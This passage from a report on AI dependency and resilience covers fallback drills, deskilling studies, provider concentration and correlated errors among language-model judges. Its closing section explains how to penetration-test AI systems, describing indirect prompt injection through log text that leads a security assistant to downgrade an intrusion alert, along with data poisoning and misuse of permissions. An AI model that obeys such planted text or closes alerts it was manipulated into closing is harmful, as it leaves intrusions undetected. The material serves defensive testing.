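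False alarms do harm here because the fallback has limits too. When the firm switches off an assistant that gives wrong answers, the backlog grows and the 12 hours begin. It may be better to withdraw the assistant only from the subject it gets wrong, such as fees, and keep using it for the rest. The firm can also set a lower threshold at which staff check a sample of recent answers before anyone switches anything off.

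In some services, operators find out late whether the model's predictions were correct. A lender, for example, does not know for months whether an applicant will repay, so it cannot compute the model's current error rate. It can watch for early signs, such as missed first payments, or ask experienced underwriters to assess a sample of applications without seeing the model's scores.

All this is harder when a firm rents its model, a problem Shelby lists among the framework's limitations. The firm can still measure drift in the data it sends and ask the model questions with known answers, but it cannot inspect the model to learn why the answers changed. He expects a shared-responsibility model that UK authorities are developing to settle who has to monitor what. Until then, a firm that rents its model should run its tests more often than one that controls its own updates.

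### A fallback exercise from start to finish

Many firms plan to rely on human oversight if their AI fails. Shelby accepts this only if the human path is staffed, the staff can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. Otherwise he calls the fallback fictional and the dependency irreducible, whatever tier the firm assigned it. He tells firms to exercise their fallbacks but does not prescribe a procedure. For the customer assistant, an exercise could run as follows.

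The firm first writes down the scenario and what counts as success. In this scenario, the provider's model will be unavailable for eight hours on a Tuesday. To succeed, the firm must keep the backlog below 4,000, staff must give no more than 3 per cent wrong answers, and someone with the authority to start the fallback must do so within 30 minutes. The firm also decides when it will end the exercise early to protect customers, such as at a backlog of 3,000, and names the person who makes that decision. The organisers calculate an expected backlog of about 2,700 after eight hours, which they can compare with the result. They tell as few people as possible about the exercise, because a manager who knows the date will put extra staff on the shift.

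On the day of the exercise, the organisers block the connection to the model without announcing it. This tests whether the monitoring detects the outage and whether the right person hears about it. They need a different test for silent degradation, because an exercise should not give real customers wrong answers. They can replay recorded queries through a copy of the system, corrupt a share of the answers and measure how long the alarm takes to go off.

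Staff then switch the assistant off, which involves more than closing its chat window. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a drill for AI agents at network operators. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a queued account update, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently that the queued changes stopped, that the credentials no longer work and that any tasks the agent delegated have ended, because a green light on a dashboard is not enough evidence. The customer assistant needs the same check if it can issue refunds, since a queued refund could go out after staff have already paid the customer by hand.

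For the next several hours the contact centre works without the assistant. The organisers record the hourly backlog, the time each query takes and the number of wrong answers. They measure accuracy by mixing in some queries with known answers, as they would when testing the assistant. They also look for practical obstacles, such as staff who have lost their logins to the refund system, or fee rules whose only current version is in the assistant's document store.

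Bringing the assistant back is part of the exercise. The firm runs the known-answer test before the assistant speaks to anyone, then sends it a tenth of the traffic and gradually increases the share. Staff record the refunds and changes they made by hand so that the assistant does not repeat them. They also decide who clears the backlog. The assistant can clear the backlog after a plain outage, but if it had been giving wrong answers, staff also have to find the customers who received them.

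Finally, the organisers compare the results with the criteria and correct the register. If half the staff could not log in and the centre managed only 1,000 queries a day, the firm has less than 11 hours, rather than 12, before it reaches its tolerance. If staff answered 10 per cent of queries wrongly, the manual path fails on correctness even though the backlog is acceptable. The firm then assigns each fault to someone and repeats the exercise after the repairs and after any large change in staffing.

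Cheaper exercises test less of the fallback. Talking through the scenario may reveal that nobody knows whom to call. Diverting a tenth of the queries to staff for a week shows whether they can still do the work. Neither exercise shows whether the centre can handle the full volume.

### Whether people keep the skill

A fallback to people relies on their ability to do the work without AI after months of doing it with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor looks. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* a study of how well doctors perform without the software.

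The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It looked only at examinations they did without the software, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before and 22.4 per cent after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

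Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors or patients, and each period lasted only three months. The season, a different mix of patients or some other change at the centres could explain part of the fall. The review treats the result as an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations at three clinics. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

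| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant difference between the first and last phases in either group. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

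This trial has weaknesses too. The doctors estimated the size of the polyps themselves. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest change in that group. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

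The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when they did the unassisted examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after the software is withdrawn. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a fallback, because people who were using the AI right up to an outage have no time to readjust. The Norwegian result is more relevant to a firm that withdraws a component permanently.

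Pedersen and colleagues mention two further studies. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that detection without the software held steady, though ordinary learning over that time could have masked a loss. Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used the software, which is a possible mechanism for deskilling.

These studies did not test how quickly a contact centre or a fraud team would lose its skill. In colonoscopy the doctor still performs the whole examination and the software only adds a marker. An analyst whose model decides which payments to hold no longer practises that decision at all, so the loss could well be greater. It makes sense for a firm to measure the loss in its own teams. It can have staff handle a random sample of cases without AI every month, which also gives them practice, and compare their accuracy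 with what it was before the AI was introduced.

### Dependence in critical infrastructure

The examples so far concern money and customer service. In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky discuss power, water, transport and communications in the United States. They point out that a failed model at a bank may cause an unnecessary fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility may cut off electricity or water.

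They share Shelby's worry about fictional fallbacks, but on a larger scale. They expect that as AI gradually replaces workers, people will have fewer opportunities to intervene in time or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still struggle with.

Shelby writes for individual firms under existing resilience rules, and his framework lets a firm find a Tier 1 dependency and then redesign its systems to remove it. Pendleton and colleagues write for federal and state governments as well as businesses, and they want resilience measures in place before AI is so embedded that changing course becomes too expensive. The argument for acting early is stronger for a utility than for a bank's contact centre, because the bank can recruit and train more staff within months, while a utility that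 has rebuilt its control room around AI may have to replace equipment as well as people.

Pendleton and colleagues also describe a mutual dependence between AI and the electricity grid. The grid increasingly relies on AI, and AI relies on data centres that need electricity, water and telecommunications. A map that only links services to their AI components would miss this loop. For example, a grid operator might use a model in a distant data centre to plan how to restore power after a blackout. On an ordinary day its engineers could switch to another provider, so the model looks substitutable. In a blackout, the telecommunications links may fail and cut off every outside provider just when the engineers need the plan. The assessor should therefore classify the component under the conditions in which the service needs it most, and the fallback has to work without the grid.

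Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, start from how much authority AI has. They argue that embodied AI, which works through physical equipment, copes with uncertainty that statistics can represent but struggles with cascading failures and crises beyond its training. They would limit its autonomy and match four modes of oversight to different sectors, according to task complexity, risk level and the severity of the consequences. A water company needs to consider substitutability, which these criteria omit, as well as autonomy, which Shelby's axes omit, because a pump controller with narrow authority can still be impossible to replace.

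The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to the US government about AI-enabled attacks on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The recommendations include helping operators use AI in their defences. That may be necessary, but it creates another dependency and complicates the choice of fallback, because an operator that needs AI to keep pace with attackers could lose it during an attack.

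Shelby leaves this combination for future work, along with the question of how many firms rely on the same provider, which no single firm can see. He also reports a May 2026 warning from the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury that the most advanced models already exceed a skilled human practitioner's cyber capabilities and work faster and more cheaply. Analysts in a security operations centre who can sort a normal day's alerts by hand may fall behind when an attacker uses AI to generate ten times as many, so the exercise should include that volume.

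## Concentration and failures that happen together

A firm can rehearse the loss of one AI component and still fail when it loses several at once. Components that share a weakness tend to fail together, which engineers call common-cause failure. With AI, the shared weakness often comes from concentration, where many functions or organisations rely on the same few models, providers or tools.

Concentration occurs at three levels. One organisation may run many functions on one model, many organisations may depend on one provider, and many providers may depend on the same cloud company, chips or software library. A firm with a good inventory can see how many of its own functions use a model, but not how many other firms use the same provider. Shelby points out that the firm also cannot reduce that shared dependence through its own safeguards.

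### How a failure spreads

| Event | Many functions on one model | Many organisations on one provider | Many providers on the same cloud, chips or library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Several fallbacks start at once and compete for the same staff | All the customers look for a replacement on the same day | The replacement may stop too |
| Withdrawal | The organisation has to retest every function by one deadline | Customers compete for the same alternatives and specialists | Several providers have to rebuild their services at once |
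| Flaw | The same mistake appears in lending, fraud checks and customer advice | Many firms misjudge the same risk | Products from different companies contain the same fault |
| Attack | One planted instruction may work in several functions | Attackers reuse one method against many customers | One malicious update reaches customers of every provider |

The contact centre from the previous section shows how fallbacks that each work alone can fail when they are needed at the same time. The centre has staff for 9,000 queries a day and could run for four days without the customer assistant before the backlog reached its limit of 4,000. Suppose the firm later uses the same model to sort complaints and check documents for new accounts, and plans to have the same staff take over that work in an outage. If the extra work takes as much time as 3,000 queries a day, the staff can handle only 6,000 queries,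 and the backlog reaches its limit in one day. If the firm switched off only the assistant in an exercise, it would still find that it had four days, so it has to rehearse losing the model in every function at once.

When organisations share a provider and it fails, they compete for the same alternatives. Suppose provider A handles 60 per cent of an industry's requests, and provider B handles the other 40 per cent and can increase its capacity by a quarter. If A stops, B can take on only a sixth of A's work. Each of A's customers may have tested the switch to B successfully, because the other customers stayed with A during the test.

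The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 spread through a shared library. LiteLLM often runs alongside the keys for every provider a firm uses, so a firm that had divided its work among four providers could lose all four keys at once.

Unlike after an outage, a withdrawn model does not come back. A provider may retire an old model, suspend one that has behaved dangerously, stop serving a customer or go out of business. A fallback that lasts 12 hours is not enough, because the firm needs another model and has to adapt and retest every prompt and tool it tuned for the old one. Pendleton and colleagues note that prominent AI laboratories recently called for slower development of their own most advanced models for safety reasons. Slower development would leave existing models running, but similar concerns could lead a provider to suspend a model that customers already use, so firms should rehearse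 for a withdrawal at short notice. A firm that runs its own copy of an openly published model is less exposed, but it has to maintain the model itself.

A flaw in a shared model may be the hardest of these events to notice, because a firm that compares its results with those of competitors that use the same model will find that the results agree.

### What financial authorities have found

Much of the official analysis of AI concentration comes from finance, where regulators were already worried about dependence on a few cloud companies. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee describes a scenario in which banks rely on a few outside models to serve customers, and an outage leaves many of them unable to make urgent payments. The committee points to a precedent in ordinary software. In July 2024, a flawed update from the security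 company CrowdStrike caused outages around the world, including at banking and payment services.

In another scenario, many banks use the same open-source components or data, and an undetected error leads them all to misjudge the same risk. When the losses occur, several large banks cut their lending at the same time. The committee compares this with the collective mispricing of debt before the 2008 financial crisis. It also worries that traders with similar models might all sell in a crisis, and that attackers might exploit the same weakness in many firms.

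The committee does not estimate how likely these scenarios are. It expects concentration to increase because models are costly to build and the same companies tend to own several layers of the industry. Widely available open-source models could reduce concentration. They make firms less dependent on a provider, but they can also spread a flaw, as in the lending scenario.

International bodies have similar concerns. According to the Bank of England, when the International Monetary Fund asked people in the industry about generative AI in capital markets, they cited herding and market concentration as a risk more than any other. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, reached conclusions similar to the committee's, according to Shelby. But the Board has also said that AI may make fund managers' trades less alike by letting them offer more customised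 investments.

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the evidence as of April 2026 still suggested financial firms were not using generative AI or agents in a way that endangered the whole system. She warned that the risks could grow quickly. In July a Bank report described the financial system as at increased risk from AI. Taaffe-Maguire (2026), in *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*, lists the report's threats as a possible stock-market bubble, cyber weaknesses and AI companies' complex debts. Reliance on a few providers is not on that list, but the debts are relevant here because a provider that cannot pay its creditors may have to stop serving its customers.

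### Oversight of critical providers

The UK has a regime for critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Its rules came into force in January 2025, but the Treasury designated no suppliers for the next eighteen months. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

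The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* names companies belonging to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added five more in November, bringing the total to nine.

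Cloud providers designated under the UK regime have to test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents to regulators, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly oversee these companies, but only for services that are critical to the financial sector. Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

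The regulators can now examine a shared provider in ways that no single customer could, but designation does not create a replacement if that provider fails, or stop a bank from running too many of its own functions on one model. The July designations cover cloud and technology companies, which may also host or resell models. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that the Treasury Committee welcomed the designations but thinks the government may also need to designate specific AI firms.

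The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has a similar regime. European authorities had designated 19 providers under it when the National Law Review reported on the UK's first four. DORA also applies to each bank's own use of AI, because an AI system that supports a financial service counts as information technology under the act. The bank therefore has to test the system's resilience, report incidents and manage the supplier.

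### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

A second provider can protect a firm against the loss of the first, provided the two do not run on the same cloud. To protect against wrong answers, the firm needs two models that make different mistakes. Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary software long before language models existed.

One way to make critical software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and take the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control parts of its wings, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much. The expected gain in reliability depends on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

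Knight and Leveson asked students at two US universities to write programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

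The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Programs from both universities failed together, so the failures did not come from students at one university learning the same bad habits. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because the computer's arithmetic had limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, the answers were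 surprisingly similar.

Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one small program and that most of the students had little professional experience. They also reject the conclusion that writing several versions is useless, and their data support them. An average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. A second version therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 50, though the factor would have been nearly 2,000 if the versions had failed independently. No more than eight of the 27 versions failed on the same input, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on every input tested.

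### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose model A misses a fault with probability pA and model B misses it with probability pB. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability pA × pB. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the two models always miss the same cases, the probability is higher:

Pr[both miss] = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

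*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses this formula for AI systems that audit other AI systems, but it works for any two components. The results below are for two fraud models that each miss 10 per cent of fraudulent payments.

| Correlation ρ | Both models miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% of frauds |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.44 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

At a correlation of 0.44, the second model misses about half of the frauds that get past the first. A bank that had assumed the models fail independently would see five times as many frauds get past both as it expected.

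For larger groups, a formula from survey sampling gives the effective number of independent opinions among *n* models:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand models are equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

Reliability engineers also use the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. Suppose two model providers are each unavailable 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from a cloud company they share, the beta factor is 0.2 and both are down together for about 18 hours a year. Better software at either provider would hardly reduce this, because nearly all of the 18 hours come from the cloud company. Moving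 one provider to a different cloud company would reduce it far more.

### Nine AI judges worth about two votes

Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' answers, and some combine several judges into a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the judges in such a panel are. Nine models from seven families each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

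The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives an effective number of

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The first five judges provided 1.96 effective votes, and the other four added only 0.22. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time.

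Hard items could produce this pattern without any deeper similarity between the models. Kohli tested this by grouping the items by how much people had disagreed about them, and difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8 per cent of the gap. The test is incomplete because models may find different items hard than people do. A third of the items also came from the group with the most human disagreement, where a model can count as wrong for siding with a large minority. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, so contested sentence pairs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

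Ghanem and Al-Bander start from the rounded figure of two votes for nine judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44, slightly higher than the one Kohli measured. They then suppose that each model misses 10 per cent of faults, and calculate that up to 46 per cent of those misses could have a shared cause, a beta factor of 0.46. IEC 61508 gives a far lower beta factor, between about 0.005 and 0.05, for electronic safety systems built to diverse designs. If the result carries over, using models from seven families gives much less protection than engineers expect from diverse hardware. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the result only indicative, because Kohli's judges were not looking for faults in a working system.

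### Why pairs of models cannot reveal the shared floor

In this calculation, every model of this kind misses the same 4.6 per cent of faults, so adding more such models cannot reduce the share of missed faults below that level. But a correlation between pairs of models does not by itself show that such a limit exists.

Two explanations fit the pairwise figures. Under the all-or-nothing explanation, every model misses the same 4.6 per cent of faults, and the models miss the remaining faults independently. Under the gradual explanation, faults vary in difficulty, and each additional model has some chance of catching even the hardest ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the share of faults that every model would miss under each explanation.

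| Number of models | All-or-nothing | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The figures are the same for one model and for two, and differ only from the third model on. A firm that has tested only pairs therefore cannot tell whether seven more models would be almost useless or would remove four fifths of the remaining misses. Under the all-or-nothing explanation, as much of the agreement as possible comes from faults that no model catches, so the true floor is at most 4.6 per cent and could be as low as zero.

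Kohli's results show how loose such a bound can be. The nine judges were wrong on 32.5 per cent of the items on average, and a correlation of 0.391 would allow a floor of about 16 per cent. But all nine were wrong on only 5.1 per cent, so most of the agreement between pairs came from items that at least one judge got right. To find the floor, an assessor should run at least three models, preferably more, on the same cases and count how often they all fail.

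### How alike language models' mistakes are

Comparing two models' answers can expose an error, but not if both models make the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, with more options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random picks.

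Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size. A firm that buys the two best models may therefore find that their remaining mistakes are unusually similar. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. The inventory should therefore record the product name and, where the provider will disclose it, what the model was built from.

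Random choice is a weak baseline for judging whether models' errors are related, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and might attract people too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for which wrong options each model tends to choose. It tests GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. The models shared some confident wrong answers, and all four got the same six questions wrong. However, the sample is small, and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

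Studies of larger panels also find that models are far from independent, but they disagree on whether voting is worthwhile. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten openly available judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors remained when the experimenters changed the model family, the prompt style or the training seed. *SynthAVE* (2026), which studies product labels for online shops, finds that a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts is equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, though the panel still outperformed each of its members. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding another family was more useful than adding another prompt.

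*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the reverse. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

The effective number alone therefore does not show whether a panel is useful. Voting can dilute the best model's answers if the others are much worse, and it helps most when the members are about equally good and make different mistakes. The formula for the effective number also measures exactly how much averaging steadies the panel's error rate only if every member's errors have the same variance, according to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026).

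### When every employer rejects the same people

Algorithmic monoculture, the use of the same or similar models by many decision-makers, can harm people who are not customers of any of them. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers who used language models to rank real CVs for the same job, with each employer interviewing the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers and unrelated rankings, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none.

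Any sensible employer would presumably have rejected some of those applicants as unsuited to the job, so the 20 per cent is not a measure of error. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can benefit applicants on average. Roughly the same number of people get jobs, but those whom the models rate highly receive several offers and can choose between them. This does not help an applicant whom every model misjudges in the same way. An assessor who examines one employer's system may find each rejection reasonable and be unable to tell that every other employer rejected the applicant too.

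### The case for concentration

Concentration has advantages. A large provider can spread the cost of a strong security team and spare data centres over thousands of customers. The Bank of England notes that banks would struggle to justify making the investment that the most powerful models require themselves. One excellent model can also beat a vote of weaker ones, as in the Colombian results. Regulators may find it easier to examine nine suppliers thoroughly than several hundred.

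Diversification also creates new weaknesses. Each extra provider adds a contract and a set of keys, and often software to connect the providers. LiteLLM was such software, and a firm that called a single provider directly did not need to install it.

What is best for each firm may still be bad for the system. Suppose thirty banks share a well-run provider that is down for 4 hours a year. If each had its own smaller provider, each would lose 10 hours a year, at different times. Sharing is better for each bank individually and cuts total downtime from 300 bank-hours a year to 120. But all thirty banks stop at the same moment, so their customers cannot turn to another of them. The Bank's committee makes the general point that firms may have neither the information nor the incentive to consider such effects, which is a good reason for regulators to do so.

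Better security reduces only some of the risks that arise when many firms rely on the same provider. A strong security team can prevent break-ins and shorten outages, but it does not correct an error that the model learned in training. Attackers will also spend more effort on a provider if one successful attack gives them access to thousands of firms.

Relying on a shared model is easiest to justify for functions that can stop for a day without much harm. For a critical function, the firm should have a fallback that does not need the model. Staff or fixed rules may be slower or less accurate, but they do not share the model's training. They may still use the same data, so a clerk who reads a faulty customer record can make the same mistake as the model.

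If the fallback is a second model, the assessor should find out which cloud, base model and libraries the two models share, and then run both on the same cases with known answers. If each model misses 20 of 200 cases, two independent models would miss about 2 of the same cases, while two models as correlated as Kohli's judges would miss about 9 of the same cases.

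## Penetration testing when behaviour is the target

Once a firm knows which services depend on AI components, and how long it could manage without them, it needs to know whether an attacker could make those components fail. Penetration testing is the established way to find out.

### What an ordinary test still covers

The NIST guide by Scarfone and colleagues divides a penetration test into four phases. In the planning phase, the client and the testers agree on goals and rules, and managers approve them in writing. In the discovery phase, the testers collect addresses, staff names and software versions, and check the software against lists of known flaws. In the attack phase, they try to exploit those flaws. The reporting phase runs alongside the other three and ends with risk ratings and advice on repairs.

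Testers usually alternate between discovery and attack. Suppose a tester exploits an outdated web server at a security operations centre and gains an ordinary user's account. The tester can then see machines that were invisible from outside, finds an administrator's password in a script and uses it to open the alert database. A scanner would have listed the web server as a possible weakness, but the tester has shown that an attacker could combine it with other weaknesses to reach the alert database.

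Ordinary penetration testing methods apply unchanged to much of an AI-dependent system. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list programming interfaces, credentials, cloud services, containers, data stores and model repositories among the parts an ordinary test covers. If an intruder can edit the security assistant's prompt file or replace its model, a tester can find and demonstrate that vulnerability in the usual way.

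An ordinary test can also cover the rules on what the assistant may do. *AI security testing*, from the AI Exchange project of the software security nonprofit OWASP, recommends sending forged tool calls straight to the software that checks permissions, bypassing the model. If that software lets the assistant's account shut down a server it should never touch, the flaw will be there on every run. A rule that exists only in the prompt will not stop a forged call. Testers can also check the document store directly by searching it as different users. If a search returns a document the user has no right to see, the store fails the test even if the model then withholds the contents.

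Scarfone and colleagues describe penetration testing as a search for ways around a system's security features. The planted document is harder to fit into this description, because the assistant is supposed to read what it retrieves.

### Penetration as induced behaviour

Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed a broader definition of penetration in July 2026. Under it, a tester has penetrated an AI-dependent system if they show that, under a stated threat model, an attacker could feasibly induce behaviour that violates an operational objective.

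An operational objective is an outcome or constraint that the system must preserve even under attack. For example, a door with face recognition must admit only authorised people. The relevant behaviour includes a model's text, classifications, rankings and tool calls, and the decisions people make because of them.

An attack is feasible only if the attacker has an influence path, which is a sequence of actions open to them that changes what the AI component does. Changing a model's weights is an influence path for someone who has broken into the model repository, but not for a member of the public. Breaking into a server can also be an influence path, so the new definition still covers ordinary penetration as a special case.

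The proposal is conceptual, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues report no tests of it on real systems.

### Four ways to change what an AI component does

Indirect prompt injection can reach the security assistant through the traces of an intrusion. The intruder can choose file names, web addresses, email headers and commands, which monitoring software copies into the alerts the assistant reads. The intruder therefore needs no account at the centre to get text into its assistant's input.

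OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing whether planted instructions reach the model separately from whether the model follows them. The tester puts a document containing the instructions into the system by the route an attacker would use, such as a ticket comment or a shared folder. The tester first checks whether the search software retrieves the document, then whether the model follows the instructions. Pasting the same text into the prompt would skip the first check and any filter on the way. Testers should also plant text in documents that seem only loosely relevant, because search software sometimes retrieves those too.

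Data poisoning usually happens earlier than injection, in the examples or feedback from which a model learns, as with the malware detector trained to ignore files containing a certain phrase. Deleting a planted document stops an injection, unless the assistant has stored the text in its memory, but a poisoned model stays wrong until someone retrains or replaces it. OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking for such lasting changes by running the model on cases with known answers. To test whether poisoning is feasible, the tester also has to find out who can alter the data and whether anyone would notice. The tester should attempt the poisoning only on a copy of the training process.

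An attacker can also cause a model to make errors by manipulating what its sensors pick up. Allahbakhsh and colleagues give the example of an inspection system that misses a critical defect because someone has manipulated what its camera sees, while every computer behind it works normally. Attackers can use lighting, sound, signs or objects. Testers of such a system need a safe site and permission to alter physical conditions. A second sensor of a different type makes the attack harder because the attacker has to manipulate the input to both at once.

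The remaining route is to misuse legitimate permissions. Suppose the security assistant may close duplicate alerts without asking anyone. An attacker can plant text that makes a new intrusion look like a duplicate and so get the alert closed. The log will show an authorised account taking a permitted action. The tester should therefore establish which actions need a person's approval.

Human approval may be a weak safeguard. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests testing whether false urgency, confusion or a long run of requests leads people to approve what they would normally refuse. Allahbakhsh and colleagues add that a reviewer offers little protection if the AI component selects the evidence the reviewer sees.

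### The six steps, with the security assistant

Allahbakhsh and colleagues turn their definition into a six-step procedure and illustrate it with the security assistant that downgrades a serious alert.

1. **Define the operational objectives.** "The assistant should be reliable" is too vague to test. Their objective is that no high-severity incident may be downgraded, closed or left unescalated without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.
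2. **Map the behaviour that affects them.** The assistant writes summaries, selects evidence, recommends a severity and updates tickets. A poor summary matters less if analysts also read the original alert.
3. **Identify where the attacker can exert influence.** The attacker in the example is an outsider with no account and no access to the prompts or the model, who can write a web page or leave text in the logs.
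4. **Define failure in advance.** The assistant fails if, for example, it recommends closing the incident despite evidence of an intrusion, or leaves that evidence out of the summary. Clumsy wording is not a failure.
5. **Run the scenarios.** The testers first confirm that the assistant handles the alert correctly without the planted text. Then they add the text and process the same alert again, many times.
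6. **Report the evidence.** The report connects what the attacker did to what the service failed to do.

In a hypothetical example of the fifth step, the testers work on a copy of the system and run the alert 50 times without the planted page. The assistant recommends a lower severity once, and the analyst rejects the recommendation. The testers then run the alert another 50 times with the page in place.

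| Stage | Runs that got this far |
|---|---|
| Alert processed with the planted page in place | 50 |
| The assistant retrieves the page | 30 |
| It recommends a lower severity | 15 |
| An automatic check lets the recommendation through | 12 |
| An analyst confirms it | 9 |

The attack succeeds in 9 of 50 runs, or 18 per cent. The rate is the product of the rates at each stage:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.18

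A team that tested only the model, by pasting the page's text into the prompt, would have reported a 50 per cent success rate, which describes the model's weakness but overstates the danger to the service. The stages also help the centre choose a repair. If the screen showed the original alert beside the summary, and analysts confirmed only 1 of the 12 recommendations as a result, the attack would succeed in 2 per cent of runs with no change to the model.

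With only 50 runs these rates have wide confidence intervals, and a real attacker would rewrite the page after each failure.

### What the report must contain

Allahbakhsh and colleagues set out a minimum evidence record with nine elements. For the constructed test, it could read as follows.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider with no account who controls a web page |
| Operational objective | No downgrade of a high-severity incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation |
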